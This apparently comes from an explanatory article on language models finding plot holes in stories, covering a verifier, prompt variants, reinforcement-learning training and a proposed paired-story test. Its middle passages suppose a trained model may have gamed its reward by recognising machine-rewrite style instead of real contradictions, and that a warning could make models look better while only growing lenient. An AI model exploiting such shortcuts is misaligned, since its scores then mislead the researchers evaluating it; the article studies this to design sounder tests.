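### A second opinion on each error

The verifier in FlawedFictions handles the last step, deciding whether a mismatch is an error. If it rejects an error proposed by the first call to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that call is repeated until the verifier accepts a proposal, the call reports no error, or five attempts have been made.

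Ahuja and colleagues also tried two changes to the prompt. The first added two worked examples, a story with an error and a story without one. The second told the model to analyse the story in writing before answering. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Localisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, default prompt | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
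| with the verifier | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| with two examples | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| with written analysis | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o, default prompt | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| with two examples | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| with written analysis | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.58 |

The verifier halved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's false alarms, but the model also caught far fewer real errors. Its threshold for reporting an error rose from −0.23 to 0.36, close to the English students' 0.41, while its discrimination, or ability to tell sound stories from flawed ones, stayed at about 1.4.

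On the longer fairy tales, it reduced false alarms from 0.64 to 0.31, but also reduced hits from 0.77 to 0.49. The localisation score rose from 0.35 to 0.50, still just below the 0.51 that a model would score by never reporting an error.

The worked examples backfired. With them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported errors in about four out of five sound stories, even though one of the two examples was a sound story. Written analysis helped GPT-4o, which raised far fewer false alarms and missed only a few more real errors, but it led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to raise more false alarms.

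The verifier also let the mistake about Halvor through. Both calls use the same model, so they are likely to share the same misreadings. Repeated attempts make this worse. Suppose that the verifier wrongly accepts one bad proposal in ten, and that the first call makes a fresh bad proposal each time. The chance that at least one gets through in five attempts is

> 1 − (1 − 0.1)^5 ≈ 0.41

A verifier might share fewer of the first one's mistakes if it is based on a different model or if it receives notes on what Halvor and the troll each know.

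### Training a model on plot holes

*Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2025) describes training Qwen2.5-7B to find plot holes with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The model read stories from FlawedFictions and answered yes or no to whether each had a plot hole. Correct answers earned a reward of 1 and wrong ones earned 0. Of the 414 stories, 70% were used for training and 15%, or about 62, for the final test.

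Accuracy on the test stories rose from 57% to 89%. The English students scored 76% on their own sample. The gain is too large to be explained by chance, even with only 62 test stories.

Gurung and colleagues mainly wanted models to reason with less computation. Their own method, LiteReason, lets the model replace some of its written reasoning with internal steps that it doesn't put into words. With this method, the model reached 87% accuracy with an average of 34 tokens per answer, down from 400 before training. When they added a penalty for long answers, accuracy rose to 94% and the average fell to six tokens. LiteReason also raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, from 33% to 60%.

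The model can write little more than the answer in six tokens, so it may have learned to spot something simpler than a contradiction. Only the flawed stories switch from the original text to GPT-4-turbo's after the first act, so the model could identify them by the change in style.

The trained model may have learned to recognize the style of machine rewrites instead of inconsistencies. Ahuja and colleagues also released a version of the benchmark that can test this, in which the consistent stories are machine rewrites like the flawed ones. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without special training, did about as well on this version as on the original. If the trained model does much worse on it than on the original, it probably learned the style.

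A yes-or-no reward causes a separate problem for bluffs. A model that mistakes Halvor's answer for an inconsistency is still scored as correct, because the story contains a real inconsistency elsewhere. The training therefore discourages misreading bluffs in consistent stories but rewards it in inconsistent ones. Rewarding the model for pointing to the sentences that contradict each other would avoid this.

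Training on more stories may not help by itself. Saxena and colleagues briefly trained models before each question in a benchmark of nested beliefs. Training on the text of the stories, without answers, brought no improvement. Training on answered questions raised accuracy by 13 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 15 for GPT-oss-20B, but didn't help Qwen-2.5-7B.

### Excusing real errors

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt warning that characters sometimes lie. It might well have stopped Claude 3.5 Sonnet from reporting Halvor's answer as an inconsistency. But it also lets a model explain away almost any contradiction in dialogue. If a character says she has never been to Paris and later reminisces about her flat there, she may be lying, or the author may have forgotten the earlier line. A model given the warning could assume she is lying without looking for a motive.

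Yang and colleagues suspect that models already do something like this. Models scored slightly lower on their two tasks for fantasy and mystery stories than for romance, science fiction and children's stories. The researchers suggest that models excuse errors in those genres as magic or as part of the mystery, even though the stories state that the characters involved have no magical powers.

The evidence for this is weak. The researchers found no clear difference between genres, and a lower score could also come from more false alarms. The FANToM results are a better reason for concern, because a prompt that made models better at noticing when a character didn't know something also made them more likely to miss when a character did know it.

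FlawedFictions might not reveal the drawback of such a warning. In several of the examples that Ahuja and colleagues print, the planted error is in the narration. For instance, some girls leave for good and then reappear, and a late October afternoon turns into a morning with blossom on the trees. A model that excused every contradiction in dialogue could still catch errors like these. It would look like a better reader because it would raise fewer false alarms while catching almost as many planted errors.

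### The same words as a lie and as a slip

Researchers could test whether a remedy improves a model's reading or only makes it more lenient by writing pairs of stories. Both stories in a pair would contain the same mismatch in the same words, but it would be a character's lie in one and the author's mistake in the other.

For example, two versions of Halvor's tale could both state that the traveller left with his bear on Christmas morning and never came back, so Halvor could not have acquired the bear. Both would include Halvor's claim that the big cat is under the stove with seven kittens, and only the situation would differ.

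| | Lie | Slip |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks about the cat | The troll | Halvor's wife, who watched the traveller leave with the bear |
| What Halvor gains if the hearer believes him | A Christmas without trolls | Nothing |
| What the hearer does next | Promises never to come again | Goes indoors to feed the cat |
| Correct report | No error | Error |

The wife's reaction matters because without it Halvor could be joking. Since both of them behave as if the cat exists, the author has most likely forgotten where the bear went.

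A model would see the two versions in separate conversations and earn a point only if it judged both correctly. It would also have to identify the sentence about the cat, so that a complaint about something else earned nothing. Always reporting an error would score zero, and so would never reporting one. If a model can't tell the versions apart, it reports an error in each with the same probability, r, and its chance of getting the pair right is

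> r × (1 − r) ≤ 1/4

A score well above 25% would therefore show that the model can tell the versions apart, however strict or lenient it is. With 100 pairs, a model that couldn't would score above 35% less than once in 50 attempts.

Yang and colleagues' annotators rejected some drafts because a lie could explain the error, and those drafts would make good starting points for the lie versions. GPT-4o repaired stories for FlawedFictions in a similar way, but the explanations it added didn't have to be lies. Human readers would first need to judge both versions of each story, and the researchers would drop any pair on which the readers disagreed.

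Each remedy could then go through the same test. If a warning about lying made a model report fewer errors in the lie versions but just as many in the slip versions, it would have improved the model's reading. If reports fell equally in both, the warning would only have made the model more lenient.
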